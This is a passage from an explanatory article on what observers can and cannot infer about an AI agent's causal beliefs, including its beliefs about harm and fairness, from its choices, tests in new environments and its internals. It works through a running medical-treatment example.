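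Unlike the ambiguity in the running example, this one concerns an interventional probability, so a trial of the second drug would settle which treatment is better. But the trial would not show what the AI had believed beforehand, since the AI might have believed something false.

### When can an observer rule out a decision?

An observer can rule out a treatment if another one looks better in every causal model the AI could have. The test reuses Manski's bounds, with q as the share of patients whose blood pressure is at level 1 anyway and r as a treatment's success rate among them. With everyone's blood pressure held at level 1, the AI could believe in any success rate between

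qr and qr + (1 − q)

The second treatment can be ruled out if its upper limit is below the first's lower limit. Bellot and colleagues prove that this condition is exact, so if neither treatment can be ruled out this way, some compatible models favour the first and others favour the second. They also give a version for agents that observe something about the patient before choosing.

In the example, q is 0.4. Treatment 1 worked for all patients at level 1 and treatment 0 worked for half of them, so the ranges are 40 to 100 per cent for treatment 1 and 20 to 80 per cent for treatment 0. Because these ranges overlap, the observer cannot rule out either treatment. If 90 per cent of patients had been at level 1, with the same success rates among them, the ranges would have been 90 to 100 per cent for treatment 1 and 45 to 55 per cent for treatment 0, and the AI would certainly choose treatment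 1. Predictions are therefore most reliable when the new situation was already common in the old environment.

The observer also has to know what will change. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will change, no past behaviour can rule out any decision.

### What the agent believes about harm and fairness

Bellot and colleagues apply the same approach to counterfactual harm. An agent grounded in the running example knows both success rates, but these are consistent with a switch from action 0 to action 1 harming anywhere from 0 to 40 per cent of patients. Two agents could therefore behave identically even if one believes the switch harms nobody and the other believes it harms 40 per cent of patients.

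The inequality printed in the paper gives a different range, 10 to 50 per cent. That is the range for the share of patients for whom both actions would succeed. It cannot be the range for harm as the paper defines it, because action 1 harms nobody under the nested model.

Behaviour reveals even less about whether an agent believes its decision is fair, meaning that the decision would have been just as successful if the person had belonged to another group. Suppose a decision succeeds for 48 per cent of women with a certain record. The agent could believe that the success rate for these women, had they been men, would have been anything from 0 to 100 per cent. That range always includes 48 per cent, so an observer can never prove from such behaviour that the agent believes it is treating the women unfairly. The observer also cannot show that the agent believes it is close to fair.

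These limits apply to the agent's beliefs. A regulator can still edit applications and test what the agent decides, and those decisions may matter more to the applicant than the beliefs behind them.

### If the agent is not perfectly rational

The results so far assume that the agent is grounded, chooses the option it considers best and pursues a goal the observer knows. Bellot and colleagues show how the ranges widen without some of these assumptions. The table gives the possible lead of treatment 1 over treatment 0, in percentage points, when blood pressure is held at level 1.

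| Assumption | Possible lead of treatment 1 |
|---|---|
| Beliefs match the original environment exactly | −40 to +80 |
| Beliefs can be slightly wrong | −55 to +88 |
| The AI's own goal counts at least 90% of real successes as successes | −64 to +82 |
| Nothing is known about the AI's goal | −100 to +100 |

An agent may also ignore small differences between options. The observer can then rule out a decision only if another is better by more than the largest difference the agent would ignore. With 90 per cent of patients at level 1, treatment 1 is better by at least 35 points, so the prediction would still hold if the agent ignored differences of up to 20 points.

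A more basic worry is that the agent's choices may not fit any single causal model. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, prove that someone's preferences between interventions can be represented by a causal model, a probability distribution and a utility function if those preferences satisfy certain axioms, and they establish when the causal model is unique. But *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) notes that this method needs an impractically large number of choices, and that people's real choices generally violate expected utility theory. Language models' choices may violate it too. GPT-5.2's two answers about the car do not fit the principle it gave, though they could fit a consistent preference for saving women.

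### Testing the agent in more environments

The simplest remedy is to test the agent in the situation in question. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) gives an example with two simulated agents, one red and one blue, that always move in the same direction. Either could be copying the other, and watching them cannot show which. The researchers forced the red agent to move left and recorded whether the blue one followed.

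The medical AI's choice for patients on the second drug would similarly distinguish model A from model B. A tester could learn more by telling the AI that the drug will hold a patient's blood pressure at level 1 with probability p and otherwise do nothing. Under model B, treatment 1 is 20 points better than treatment 0 if the drug does nothing and 40 points worse if it works, so the AI should switch to treatment 0 once p exceeds one third. The tester can infer from the switching point how large the AI believes the difference to be.

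In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) use switching points like this to reconstruct a whole causal model. They prove that for almost all decision problems of a certain kind, an agent that chooses optimally under a large enough set of known changes to its environment must have learned the true causal model of everything that affects its payoff. If its choices are only nearly optimal, an observer can recover an approximate model. The theorem assumes that the agent's action does not alter the circumstances that determine its payoff, so it does not apply to most courses of medical treatment.

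*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that act in sequence. An observer can estimate the transition probabilities of an agent's environment by asking the agent to choose between pairs of long tasks. If the agent's choices are merely consistent with its own beliefs, the method recovers those beliefs instead. The method may reveal nothing if the agent cares only about the next step.

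Even if these methods worked perfectly, they would recover only interventional probabilities, which are the same under the nested, independent and offset models. An observer could therefore know everything the agent expects from each action and still not know whether it believes action 1 would have succeeded on the attempt where action 0 failed.

### Looking inside

Models A and B require different calculations, so an AI's internal workings might show which one it uses. An observer would not need to understand all of those workings, because good evidence of one assumption could be enough to predict the AI's choice. If the AI treats blood pressure as sharing no hidden cause with the result, its beliefs for level 1 have to match the success rates already seen there, 50 per cent for treatment 0 and 100 per cent for treatment 1, so it would choose treatment 1.

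Such evidence is hard to get because explanations of a network's internals can also be ambiguous. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several parts of the same network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that several algorithms could each fit its internal states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that most methods for tracing a network's computations explain the choice of a single token, while an agent's decision may span thousands. An internal explanation is therefore most useful when it predicts what the AI will do in a new situation and someone can test the prediction by running the AI in that situation.
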